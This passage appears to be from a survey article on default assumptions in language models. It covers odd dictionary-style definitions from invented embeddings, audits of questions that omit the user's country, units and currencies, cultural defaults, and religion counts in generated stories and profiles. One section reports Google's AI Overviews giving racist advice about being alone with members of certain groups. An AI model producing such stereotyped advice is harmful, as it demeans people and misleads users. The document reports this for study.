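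The 2018 request can't explain GPT-2's output. Both sizes that Watkins tested produced the full sentence, but OpenAI trained them on web pages that Reddit users had linked to by December 2017. The full name was also common long before the request. A simpler explanation is that writers who begin with "a member of the" need the name of an organization to finish the phrase, and "Mormon" isn't one. The request may have strengthened the habit in text that later models learned from.

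### A definition with no word to define

Neither dictionaries nor likely phrases explain the most common answer. No dictionary would define a word as "a person who is a member of a group" or "a person who is not a person". GPT-2 small, Pythia 12B and OpenLLaMa 3B all produced the second definition.

Another reader proposed an explanation for these contradictions based on attention, the mechanism that copies information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting the next one. The model starts with a common frame for definitions, such as "a … who is not a …", and fills the first gap with a common noun like "person". Filling the second gap requires information about the word being defined, which is normally supplied by an attention head, one of the many units that do this copying. With an invented embedding, there may be nothing useful to copy, in which case the prediction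 follows simple patterns that the word's meaning would usually override. One of these patterns is repetition, and "person" fits the grammar, so the model writes it again.

The reader made three predictions:

1. If an experimenter blocks attention to the first "person" while the model is choosing the final word, the definition should become sensible, such as "a person who is not a librarian".
2. The repeated word should take the lead in a fairly early layer of the network. A tool called the logit lens can show this, because it converts the model's internal state at any layer into a prediction of the next token.
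3. With a real word in the prompt, the model should settle on the final word in a later layer, since it then has a meaning to retrieve.

A commenter suggested testing the third prediction on "goy", whose definition should end with "Jew". If the model still wrote "a person who is not a person" with attention blocked, the commenter would conclude that the contradiction came from the invented embedding, not from a lack of information. There appear to be no published results for any of the three predictions, although the models are public and some are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

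The recorded outputs broadly fit the hypothesis. Watkins had expected the empty string to produce definitions of silence, absence or non-existence. It didn't, and Watkins compared the behaviour to guessing the definition of a word one can't see or hear. The vague definitions about members of a group look like such guesses, as do the circular definitions that many models gave, such as "a state of being in a state of being".

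Missing information alone doesn't explain the word "clergy", though, which repeats nothing earlier in the sentence and is much more specific than "group". The hypothesis also needs the dictionary explanation. When a prompt asks for a definition but doesn't supply a readable word, the model still has the information that a definition should come next, so it would naturally default to common dictionary phrasing. The two explanations together cover more of the outputs than either does alone, but the combined explanation remains a guess.

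### Layer normalization

Several readers objected that the survey of invented embeddings had overlooked layer normalization. This operation shifts a vector so that its numbers average zero and then rescales it to a standard length, so the parts of the model that receive the result see only its direction. Leaving out a final adjustment that the model learns in training, the formula is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{x-\bar{x}\,\mathbf{1}}{\lVert x-\bar{x}\,\mathbf{1}\rVert}$$

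where d is the number of dimensions, x̄ is the average of the numbers in x, and **1** is a vector made up entirely of ones. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe the subtraction as removing the part of x that points along **1**.

The objection matters because the survey varied distance from the centroid, and the first normalization removes length. Distance also changes the mixture of two directions, the centroid's and the random one that Watkins added to it. Watkins measured GPT-J's centroid at 1.718 from the origin. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the mixture. The table shows how closely an invented embedding lines up with each direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It ignores the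 subtraction step, which removes only one of the 4,096 dimensions.

| Distance from the centroid | Alignment with the centroid's direction | Alignment with the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 1.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Near the centroid, every sample gives the model almost the same input, so nearly identical definitions are unsurprising there. The centroid's direction and the random direction balance at a distance of about 1.72. GPT-J's definitions of people outside the clergy begin at 1.25, and those of people outside the Church of England begin at 2, so the named institutions appear at roughly the distances where the random direction starts to dominate. This makes the layers in the survey seem less mysterious, but it doesn't explain why a random direction should produce definitions that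 mention a church.

An embedding's length still matters after the first step, because each layer adds its results to the original vector and not to the normalized copy. A reader of Watkins's earlier work described how this could make a word unreadable. An early attention step might mark one position as holding the word to be defined, and a later step might use that mark to find the word and copy its meaning. If the embedding is enormous, the mark is a tiny fraction of the total, and normalization shrinks it almost to nothing. The later step then can't find the word, and the model gives a generic definition. The reader, who hadn't checked any of this, thought something similar would happen if the embedding were close to zero.

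GPT-J's long run of vegetable definitions for "broccoli" limits the idea, because the mark would have to persist through a roughly hundredfold increase in length for that word.

Watkins at first thought layer normalization was a plausible cause, but later concluded that it could not play a central role, because the empty-string results need no invented embedding.

That conclusion is too strong, because the empty-string results don't rule out an effect of unusual lengths in the survey. Those lengths could still cause many of the vague answers at extreme distances. An empty string and an unreadable embedding might both leave the model with no word to define. Layer normalization also acts on ordinary tokens, so it still applies in the empty-string prompt.

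Mistral 7B and the OpenLLaMa models use a simpler operation called RMSNorm, which rescales a vector without first subtracting the average. In the survey, Mistral 7B and three of the OpenLLaMa models still produced clergy definitions, so the subtraction step can't be essential. The rescaling, which both operations share, remains a possible factor.

### Genealogy, code and old books

Watkins's only concrete suggestion about the Mormons was FamilySearch, a free genealogy website that the church runs. Light Planet's *Mormon Glossary and Vocabulary* describes the church's collection of genealogical data as the largest in the world, and several training corpora might include pages from FamilySearch. But family records consist mainly of names, dates and places. Training on them would make a model more likely to output names, dates and places, and it isn't clear why it would produce a definition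 of someone *outside* the church. Watkins also saw that FamilySearch doesn't explain why the definitions mention the Church of England. Digitized parish records might, but the Catholic Church keeps parish records too.

A reader suggested an explanation based on database queries and other code, where an empty pair of quotation marks can match every item in a list or none. This might connect an empty string with membership and non-membership. But it can't explain why the same definitions appeared in the main survey, where an invented embedding stood between the quotation marks, or why they mention clergy.

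Watkins also noticed that the royal family, the Church of England, the clergy and the House of Lords all belong to one old hierarchy. The monarch heads the church, and some of its bishops sit in the Lords. The outputs made surprisingly few references to modern technology and reminded Watkins of medieval thinking, but Watkins called this comparison free association and did not seriously propose that the models share a medieval world view.

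Old reference books are a more ordinary explanation for the antique tone. One GPT-J definition mentions "the present king, George III", who died in 1820. Another describes a head covering that women wear "in the East Indies". A third describes a "univalve mollusk of the family Mytilidae", although the Mytilidae are mussels and have two shells. GPT-J seems to have learned the style of such books without getting the facts right. Websites can freely copy out-of-copyright dictionaries. Wordnik's page for "gentile", for example, includes an entry from the *Century Dictionary*, an American work of about 1890.

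If these definitions come from the training text rather than the network's design, a similar network trained on different text should produce different ones. The closest test is the reader's single attempt with Cosmo-1B, which gave a definition about mathematical functions. Cosmo-1B's model-written training text included a lot of textbook-style material, so a mathematical definition makes sense. But the result is weak evidence, because models trained on ordinary web text occasionally gave mathematical definitions too. Pythia 6.9B produced "the set of all sets that are not members of themselves", and OpenLLaMa 3B produced "the empty set". A few hundred samples each from Cosmo-1B and a web-trained model of similar size, with the same prompts and temperature, would be a much better comparison.

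## Audits of questions that leave out the country

Many people ask chatbots about taxes, overtime or pensions without saying where they live, while few ask for the definition of an empty string. A wrong guess about the country can cost them money. Wang and Suresh cite a 2026 trade-press report of accountants correcting AI tax guidance that applied United States rules to Canadian taxpayers. Most of the seven models in their audit date from 2025 or 2026, so the results are much better evidence about current chatbots than those of the definition experiments.

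### Sixty questions about public rules

The 60 prompts are short phrases such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote matching English and Chinese versions. Four of the models come from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

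Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three system prompt conditions. A system prompt is an instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's text. The first condition had no system prompt, the second had an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and the third had an instruction to give only the single best answer. The total was 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 answers.

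One bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each answer, labelled all the answers by whether they relied on the rules of the United States, China, another single place, several places or no particular place. A sixth label covered refusals and off-topic replies. A second coder independently labelled 150 of the answers and agreed on 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.78 for the six labels and 0.72 when they were reduced to "one place" and "anything else". This agreement is good, but because the coders disagreed on one answer in six, a difference of a few percentage points between two groups of answers means little.

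The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind in the first and third conditions.

| System prompt | Developers | Prompt language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single place | Several places | No particular place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
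| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer only | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer only | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer only | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer only | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

The "helpful assistant" condition gave results close to those with no system prompt, except that the Chinese-developed models compared countries less often and wrote more generic answers.

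When told to give a single answer, the seven models together applied United States rules to 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese rules to 53.3% of the Chinese ones. With no system prompt, the shares were 23.6% and 51.0%. The instruction roughly tripled the American share in English but hardly changed the Chinese share in Chinese. The 74.5% figure shows which country the models put first when they can give only one answer, but it greatly overstates how often they applied American rules without the instruction, when most of their English answers compared several countries or stayed general.

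Wang and Suresh describe the forced condition as pressure to commit to one country. That description fits the English answers, but not the Chinese-developed models' answers to Chinese prompts. In the forced condition, the share of those answers based on Chinese rules fell from 61.7% to 46.1%, and the share that were generic rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. Apparently, a model can meet a demand for one answer with an abstract sentence, without committing to a country.

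### Measuring the language gap

To put a number on the effect of language, Wang and Suresh subtract the share of English answers that use Chinese rules from the share of Chinese answers that do:

$$\Delta_{\text{China}} = p(\text{Chinese rules} \mid \text{Chinese prompt}) - p(\text{Chinese rules} \mid \text{English prompt})$$

With no system prompt, the four American-developed models used Chinese rules in 103 of 240 answers in Chinese (42.9%) and one of 240 answers in English (0.4%), a gap of 42.5 percentage points. Each set of 240 answers came from giving 60 prompts to each model. The share of answers that used United States rules was 28.3 points higher in English than in Chinese, and this gap rose to 69.6 points when the models had to give one answer.

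Both gaps were positive in all seven models under all three conditions. The developer's country mattered much less than the language of the prompt. Averaged over the conditions, the American-developed models applied American rules to 0.7% of the Chinese prompts, and the Chinese-developed models applied Chinese rules to 3.3% of the English ones.

The size of the effect varied a lot. Over the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used United States rules in 25.0% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 53.9%. One of the American-developed models barely showed the China gap. The four models' average gap in the forced condition is 57.9 points, and Wang and Suresh report that leaving out one model can raise it to 76.7, so that model's gap must be about 1.7 points, or one answer in 60. The model counts towards the seven out of seven, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

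The gap of 42.5 points is also uncertain. Wang and Suresh redrew the models and prompts at random 5,000 times, allowing repeats, and the middle 95% of the recalculated gaps ran from 17.1 to 65.0 points. This range is only a rough guide to what another model would do, because they tested just four models and didn't choose them at random from all chatbots.

### What the language gap leaves open

Wang and Suresh say the audit can't identify a cause. The gap could come from the pretraining corpus, alignment training, the wording of the translations, or hidden instructions that a vendor adds to adapt its service to a region. Vendor instructions can't explain everything, because the gap also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models, which the researchers ran on their own machines with no vendor involved. Of the three Chinese-developed models, Qwen3.5 9B gave Chinese rules in response to Chinese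 prompts most often, at a rate of 68.3%.

The translations are more questionable, because the Chinese prompts contain more evidence about the likely country than the English ones. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, whereas Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. One prompt also uses the Chinese term for "administrative reconsideration", which is the name of a procedure with its own national statute in China. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a reasonable inference from the prompts. Running the same 60 prompts in traditional characters would show how much the script matters.

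English prompts can also contain hints. One is about "Value-added tax or consumption tax systems", and the United States has no federal value-added tax. Prompts like this may explain part of the 21.2% of forced English answers in which American-developed models chose a place other than the United States or China, though the published tables don't break that figure down by country.

The audit covers only two languages, so it can't show whether a model answering a Spanish prompt applies the rules of Spain, Mexico or the United States. Spanish would be a harder test than Chinese because no single country has most of its speakers.

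### Default currencies and units

Leaving out a unit of measurement is a milder kind of underspecification. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui, Park and colleagues, 2025) asked seven open models for GDP per capita, food prices and distances between cities without specifying a currency or unit. The models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Aya Expanse families, are older than most in the jurisdiction audit.

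The models gave GDP per capita in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time. They always gave food prices per pound for the United States and per kilogram for countries that use kilograms. They gave all distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan in kilometres, and 73% of distances between American cities in miles.

The 80% is not a sign that the models took the user for an American, because every question named a country, and economists and international bodies normally report GDP in dollars. The units for food and distance followed the country in the question. If the models had assumed an American reader throughout, they would have given the distance from Berlin to Munich in miles.

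More troubling, models can become less accurate when users ask for a different currency or unit. Bui and colleagues scored accuracy as 100 minus the average percentage error, counting any error above 100% as 100%. The models averaged 63 on GDP in dollars, and all of them scored lower in other currencies. Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but 29 on the same questions per pound, although converting between the two takes one multiplication.

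Asking in the matching language didn't solve the problem. With prompts in Turkish, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 points lower for answers in Turkish lira than for answers in dollars. Telling models to reason step by step removed much of the error but made the answers longer. Bui and colleagues estimate that a GDP figure in Eritrean nakfa can cost up to 300% more to generate than the same figure in dollars. Users who depart from a harmless default can therefore still get worse or more expensive answers. Current models reason much better than these did, so the errors have probably shrunk, though longer reasoning still costs more.

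### Clues about the user

Some questions clearly depend on where the user lives but don't say where that is. In the benchmark *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026), one user asks for the best law school "in the country", and another asks which of "our banks" pays the best interest. The benchmark pairs each of 1,936 questions with earlier conversations and one fact about an invented user, such as country, age or religion. Qwen3.5 27B, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered each question. Qwen3.5 27B also judged whether each answer, including its own, suited the user.

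Answers to location questions fitted the user's country 9.8% of the time when the prompt gave no information about the user, and 99.7% of the time when it supplied the country.

The 9.8% alone does not show a Western default, because the benchmark's users live in different countries and a model that always assumed one country would be right only for the users who live there. If ten countries appeared equally often, always assuming the same one would score 10%. Okite and colleagues provide better evidence by sorting the same answers by the place they assumed. Most of each model's answers assumed the United States or another Western setting, and the models generally did not point out that the country was missing. Many of the generic answers also leaned towards the West.

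The models scored almost perfectly when the country was supplied, so they have enough information about other countries to answer. They are much less reliable at inferring the country from something the user mentioned earlier. When given the one past conversation that revealed the country, they tailored 82.6% of their answers to the right one. Gemini 3 Flash correctly interpreted "our banks" as Indian banks based on a remark about community leaders in Bengaluru. GPT-5.4-mini recommended Harvard, Yale and Stanford for law school despite a past conversation about volunteering and Canadian historical records.

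In practice, a chatbot would have to find the conversation that contains the missing detail among many others. Across all question types, Qwen3.5 27B's answers suited the user 46.1% of the time with no history, 49.0% with a history of 50 conversations, and 74.4% with only the relevant conversation. A memory feature may therefore do little to correct a default, even when the user gave the detail weeks ago.

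*Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's finding that the user's name is the most common single entry in ChatGPT's memory. The study collected 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and put each into a system prompt that began "My name is". The models answered open questions about food, clothing and traditions. A judging model decided whether each answer favoured the culture of a given country, and agreed with human annotators on 95% of a sample of 300.

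To isolate the effect of the name, Pawar and colleagues took the share of answers that favoured the associated culture and subtracted the share that did so when the prompt had no name. For Llama 3.1 8B, Korean and Russian names raised the share of Korean and Russian suggestions by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had no such effect, and in some models they lowered the share for their own culture.

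When a name was common in several countries, answers tended to favour one of them. "James" scored about 12% for the United States, 5.5% for the United Kingdom and 0.6% for Canada. A Canadian called James would therefore benefit little from a chatbot that remembered his name. A person with a Korean name who grew up in Chicago might get suggestions for a country they have never lived in.

The answers without a name most often favoured Japan and India rather than any Western country, which is surprising given the other studies. The measure may partly explain this, because a judge can easily link sushi or a sari to a culture, while jeans and a sandwich may not seem to belong to any (another effect of markedness). The task also differs from those in the other studies, and a model that suggests Japanese food to an unknown user could still apply American tax law to them. The models were mostly small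 and are now old, and newer ones might make different suggestions.

### Is the unlabelled answer Western?

*Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) tested whether a model's metaphors are culturally neutral when the prompt names no culture. Neutral metaphors should be no closer to American ones than to Indian or Brazilian ones. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and also with no culture named. They collected 20 metaphors for each of five concepts in each of the six conditions, or 600 in total, all in English.

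They computed a sentence embedding for each metaphor and averaged the 20 embeddings in each group. They then checked whether the unlabelled average was closer to the American average than to each of the others. The table lists the statistically significant differences.

| Concept | Unlabelled metaphors closer to the US than to | Unlabelled metaphors closer to another country than to the US |
|---|---|---|
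| Time | India, Brazil | None |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | None |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | None | Japan |
| Family | None | None |

Of the 20 comparisons, six point towards the United States, two point away from it and twelve show no clear difference. Both results for freedom and the one for success only just pass the 5% threshold, and one or two of 20 comparisons could do so by chance. The evidence for an American default therefore comes from the results for time and death.

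The unlabelled metaphors for death might lie closer to the American ones because the word "India" or "China" produced one specific image again and again, not because they are especially American. Seventeen of the 20 Indian metaphors compared death to a clay pot that breaks, so that the air inside rejoins the sky, and most of the Chinese ones described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. Almost any other metaphor would be far from such uniform groups. Chang and colleagues note that the unlabelled metaphors were often poetic but had no clear ties to one culture's symbols. The United States was also the only Western country in the test, so the results cannot distinguish an American default from a broader Western one.

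A larger test of the same idea covered image generators. Many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image, usually without showing the rewritten prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected these rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They started with 280 everyday English prompts that named no place, such as "a living room". They then made 31 more versions of each prompt, each naming a place and written in a language spoken there, for a total of 8,960 prompts.

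Their score for each place is

$$1-\cos(e_{0},\,e_{c})$$

where e₀ is the embedding of the rewritten prompt with no place and e_c is the embedding of the one for place c. Identical texts score 0. The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, from 0.21 to 0.31. The United Kingdom came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, and Finland was at the other end, with up to 0.47. The rewritten description of an unspecified scene was thus closest to the description of the same scene in America.

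The unlabelled prompts were all in English, so naming Finland also meant switching to Finnish. But language alone can't explain the order, because Germany, with prompts in German, came third, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were in English.

Exaggeration can also produce a high score, as with the Indian metaphors. The rewriting models put snow, pine and birch into Finnish scenes even when the prompt was about advertising or politics, and they filled Swiss scenes with chalets and fondue. These details increase the distance between the labelled and unlabelled text without making the unlabelled text any more American.

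To test whether the rewriting affects the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts for four English-speaking places to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos appeared for Australia, and cobblestones and pubs for the United Kingdom, only with the rewritten prompts. Images of the United States from the original prompts contained nothing culturally distinctive. For India, the models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. A place can therefore be close to the unlabelled default, as the United Kingdom is, and still be drawn with stereotypes once the user names it.

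Together, these tests are moderate evidence of an American lean. The image study is the stronger one because the same country ranked last in systems from two companies. Both tests show only that an unlabelled answer is closer to one labelled answer than to another, not how American it is.

### When the prompt names the group

These findings are easy to confuse with a controversy over Google's AI in August 2026. Some people who typed into Google Search that they were alone with a member of some group received racist advice from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the search results. Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported this on 20 August in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*. A week later, Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) covered users' accusations that Gemini, Google's family of models, was biased.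 Outlook India's *'Call The Police'* (2026) cited a test by the German broadcaster DW, which reportedly got different responses for Indians than for other nationalities.

In the best-documented comparison, *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, search technology specialist Mitra (2026) reproduced the hostile answer and then replaced "muslim" with "christian" and "hindu". Neither replacement seemed to produce the same harmful response, but other users reported harmful answers about other religions and identities. Mitra suggests that the results depend on the user's location and the time of the search, and that Google may sample its answers at random. A handful of searches can't show how common the problem was.

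The users in this episode named the nationality or religion themselves, so the model was applying a stereotype rather than a default. None of the audits above would have detected it, and asking the user for a country would not have helped.

### Assuming or asking

Whether a default is reasonable depends on how often it is right and how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a default suits a share p of the people who ask a question, a wrong answer costs the others w, and replying to a clarifying question costs everyone c. Asking is better on average when

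$$(1-p)\,w > c$$

Suppose that 80% of the people who ask a tax question in English live in the United States (an invented figure), that an answer based on the wrong country's rules wastes ten minutes, and that telling the model which country they live in takes ten seconds. Assuming everyone is American then wastes an average of two minutes per person, so the model should ask. If the question is about the distance between two American cities, converting from the wrong unit might take five seconds. Assuming everyone is American then wastes only one second on average, so asking would be a nuisance.

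The language of the prompt is fair evidence about p. Someone who writes in simplified Chinese probably has mainland China in mind more often than someone who writes in English has the United States in mind. But averages don't show that a default that suits 80% of people fails the same 20% every time. That 20% includes the immigrants and international students who are least able to spot the wrong country's rules. For them, w could be a missed deadline or a benefit they never claim.

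Asking has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. The model may have to ask more than once, since a user who asks about the minimum wage and then names the United States still hasn't named a state. Newcomers may also struggle with follow-up questions that use official terms they don't know. If the model has to answer first, it can name the country at the top of the answer or, as Wang and Suresh suggest, briefly compare several countries.

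A note such as "This covers US federal law" takes a second or two to read and states an assumption that would otherwise be hidden. It seems the best choice for most questions that leave out the country. A clarifying question seems better only when the rest of the answer would be useless to someone elsewhere, which is true of drafting a contract but probably not of listing the usual protections for tenants.

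None of these studies tested whether either remedy helps real users, and the jurisdiction audit doesn't measure how often models already use them. It has no separate label for answers that ask where the user lives. Its "US" label covers both answers that begin "In the United States" and answers that cite American agencies without stating the country, although only the second kind would mislead a careful reader. In the forced condition, the instruction to answer directly discourages clarifying questions. Relabeling the 2,520 answers by whether each one states its country or asks for the user's would take little work and would show how many of the American answers assumed the US without saying so.

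## Counts of religions in generated stories, profiles and advice

No single character's religion is an error, so researchers look for religious defaults by counting. They send an open prompt many times, label the religion of each character or answer, and compare each religion's share with its share of a reference population. Religious groups also appeared in the definition experiments, but those had no reference population for comparison.

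One simple comparison is the representation ratio, which divides a group's share of the output by its share of the population:

$$R_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the output}}{\text{share of group } g \text{ in the population}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a group's share of the output equals its share of the population. Muslims make up 19% of the population of Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India, but appear in only 1% of GPT-4 Turbo's stories about births there. Their ratio is 1/19, or about 0.05. Hindus make up 80% of the population and appear in 98% of the stories, so their ratio is about 1.2.

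The Hindu ratio looks harmless only because a group with 80% of the population can't have a ratio above 1.25, which it reaches when no other group appears. Ratios for small groups are more revealing but noisier. A second story about Muslims in every hundred would have doubled the Muslim ratio. Still, if each story had a 19% chance of being about Muslims, the probability of getting at most one in 100 would be below one in ten million. In Odisha, where Muslims are 2% of the population, 100 stories drawn at that rate would include no Muslims about 13% of the time.

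### Births, weddings and deaths in India

The figures for Uttar Pradesh come from *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), for which Seth, Choudhary and colleagues collected 7,200 stories from GPT-4 Turbo. Each prompt asked for a 500-word story about a birth, wedding or death ritual in one of four Indian states. Half of the prompts also asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. The researchers counted castes in those stories and religions in the other half.

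The researchers read the stories by hand and looked for signs of religion such as a mosque, a Hindu god or prasad, the food that Hindu temples give out after prayers. They generally excluded the roughly 8% of stories whose signs were unclear or contradictory. They compared the results with the 2011 census.

Each prompt had three versions, and the model wrote 100 stories for each combination of version, ritual and state. The plain version started afresh each time. The other two showed the model its earlier stories and asked for either "another story" or "a different story". The table gives some results as percentages. "General castes" are those outside the groups that qualify for India's affirmative action programmes.

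| Group and setting | Population | Plain request | "Another" | "A different" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindus, births in Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 98 | 95 | 100 |
| Muslims, births in Uttar Pradesh | 19 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Hindus, deaths in Odisha | 94 | 83 | 46 | 3 |
| Other religions, deaths in Odisha | 4 | 17 | 54 | 97 |
| General castes, births in Uttar Pradesh | 20 | 76 | 73 | 65 |
| General castes, births in Rajasthan | 27 | 70 | 16 | 27 |

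Muslims make up an average of 9% of the population in the four states. Averaged over all states and rituals, they appeared in about 0.2% of the stories from the plain prompt, 1.7% when the prompt asked for another story and 0.1% when it asked for a different one. The more explicit request for variety therefore did no better than the plain prompt. But neither request mentioned religion, so the model could comply by changing the plot. Seth and colleagues note that asking directly for a Muslim wedding does produce one, but they object that a minority shouldn't need a special request to appear.

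Odisha is an exception: when the prompt asked for a different death story, 97% of the stories involved neither Hindus nor Muslims, which gives the "other religions" group a ratio of about 24. Many of these stories described a tribal ritual, usually without naming a tribe. Tribal communities make up 22% of Odisha's population, but the census counts only 4% of the state's people under other religions, so part of the excess may come from how the census classifies tribal people. The article's text says that the plain prompt overrepresented Hindus in every state and for every ritual, but its chart shows Hindus underrepresented in the Odisha death stories.

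Asking for a different story changed caste more readily than religion. In Rajasthan, it brought the castes in birth stories almost exactly into line with the population, though in Uttar Pradesh it barely helped. One likely reason caste changed more readily is that the caste prompts used the word "caste". A model that has to name a caste, and has its earlier choices in context, has an obvious way to vary the next story.

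A model can represent each group in the right proportion and still combine the groups unrealistically. About 2% of marriages in Rajasthan cross the three broad caste groups that the researchers compared. When asked for a story about another wedding, the model paired partners from different groups more than half the time. Random pairing would give 63%, so the model seems to have assigned each partner's caste largely independently of the other's.

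Seth and colleagues suspect a "winner-takes-all" effect, in which a group with a small lead in the training text appears in nearly all of the output. They reason that the training text must contain plenty about Indian Muslims, so a lack of data can't explain their absence. The results fit this idea but don't establish it, because the researchers had no access to the training text. If 98% of GPT-4 Turbo's training text about birth rituals in Uttar Pradesh was about Hindus, its stories would match that share without amplifying it. Prompts about rituals may also favour Hindus more than prompts about a day at the office. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and all the prompts were in English.

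### Profiles with a blank for religion

The prompts in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* required the model to state a person's religion, whereas the Indian prompts let the model decide how to show it. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Command R+ for a 200-word description of a person, followed by a list of attributes with six choices for religion: Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and unaffiliated. Some prompts supplied only a first name, while others described the person, for example as "a Hispanic man" or a member of a generation.

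Most answers were "Christian" or "unaffiliated", but their shares varied widely. In five profiles for each of the 100 most popular American names for each sex, GPT-4o mini made 53.6% of the men and 86.4% of the women Christian, and nearly all the others unaffiliated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made only 6.2% of the men and 43.0% of the women Christian.

The choice of names could reverse this pattern. All four models described 72% to 82% of people with "white" names as Jewish, and two often gave their profession as rabbi. The researchers picked these names from New York City birth records because they were the most specific to white babies. When the prompt said that the person was white, GPT-4o mini made every one of them Christian. The Jewish majority therefore reflects a handful of unusual names and is weak evidence of how the models portray white people in general.

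The study compares its counts with surveys of the United States. It reports the size of each difference as Cohen's h,

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{q}$$

where p is the share in the output and q is the American share, so a reader can work back to q. For people with no particular ethnicity, q comes to about 70% Christian. GPT-4o mini made 62% of them Christian when the prompt gave a name and 78% when it gave a description, and neither figure differs significantly from 70%.

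The paper concludes that the models overrepresent both Christian and unaffiliated people. GPT-4o mini's male characters, however, were Christian less often than American men (about 67%), while its female characters were Christian more often than American women (about 76%). Other religions were underrepresented, but the shortage was small in absolute terms. Among 500 men, GPT-4o mini produced no Hindus or Jews, who make up about 1% and 2% of American men.

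Age had a much stronger effect, particularly when the prompt stated it. The table gives the percentage of Christians in GPT-4o mini's profiles. The American shares were calculated from the published values of h.

| Generation | Prompt gives a typical name | Prompt states the generation | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Boomers (born 1946–1964) | 86 | 100 | 79 |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 58 | 52 | 71 |
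| Millennials (1981–1996) | 60 | 0 | 58 |
| Generation Z (1997–2012) | 54 | 0 | 56 |
| Generation Alpha (2013–2023) | 46 | 2 | 66 |

Older Americans are more likely to be Christian than younger ones. GPT-4o mini roughly reproduced this difference when the prompt gave only a name, with a gap of 21 points between Baby Boomers and Millennials. The gap grew to 100 points when the prompt stated the generation. All four models made every Baby Boomer Christian when the generation was stated, compared with 50% to 86% when the prompt gave only a name. The figures for stated generations therefore reflect a stereotype more than a default.

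Whether the United States is the right comparison depends on the prompt. The names came from American records, so they are some evidence that the person is American. A prompt for a description of "a woman" gives no evidence of nationality except its language. Compared with the world's population, the 78% from descriptions would be nearly three times too high. The researchers advise caution with the religion scores because the models' training data covers other countries.

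Another problem is that listing the options may, as the researchers acknowledge, lead a model to choose one it would not otherwise have mentioned. The list also has no option for leaving religion out, so the results can't show how often a model would give a character a religion without being prompted to.

Some prompts produce mostly agnostic characters. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models a person's answers to 24 yes-or-no questions from a personality test and no other information about that person. GPT-4o made 85% of the resulting characters agnostic and 13% Christian, while GPT-3.5 made 91% agnostic and 4% Christian. When the researchers changed the answers to maximize the score for "psychoticism", a scale that covers traits such as hostility and nonconformity, GPT-4o produced no Christians.

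These characters aren't a random sample of people, because GPT-4o simulated the original test answers from the demographics of a group of young people with an average age of about 19. But more than half of Americans of that generation are Christian. The same company's models can thus make most characters Christian when given a popular name and most of them agnostic when given a personality test.

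### Everyday advice

Current models usually leave religion out of advice about a marriage or a bereavement, at least on the questions tested in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers belong to a consortium of faith-based universities in the United States. They asked 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 150 questions that don't mention religion, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?"

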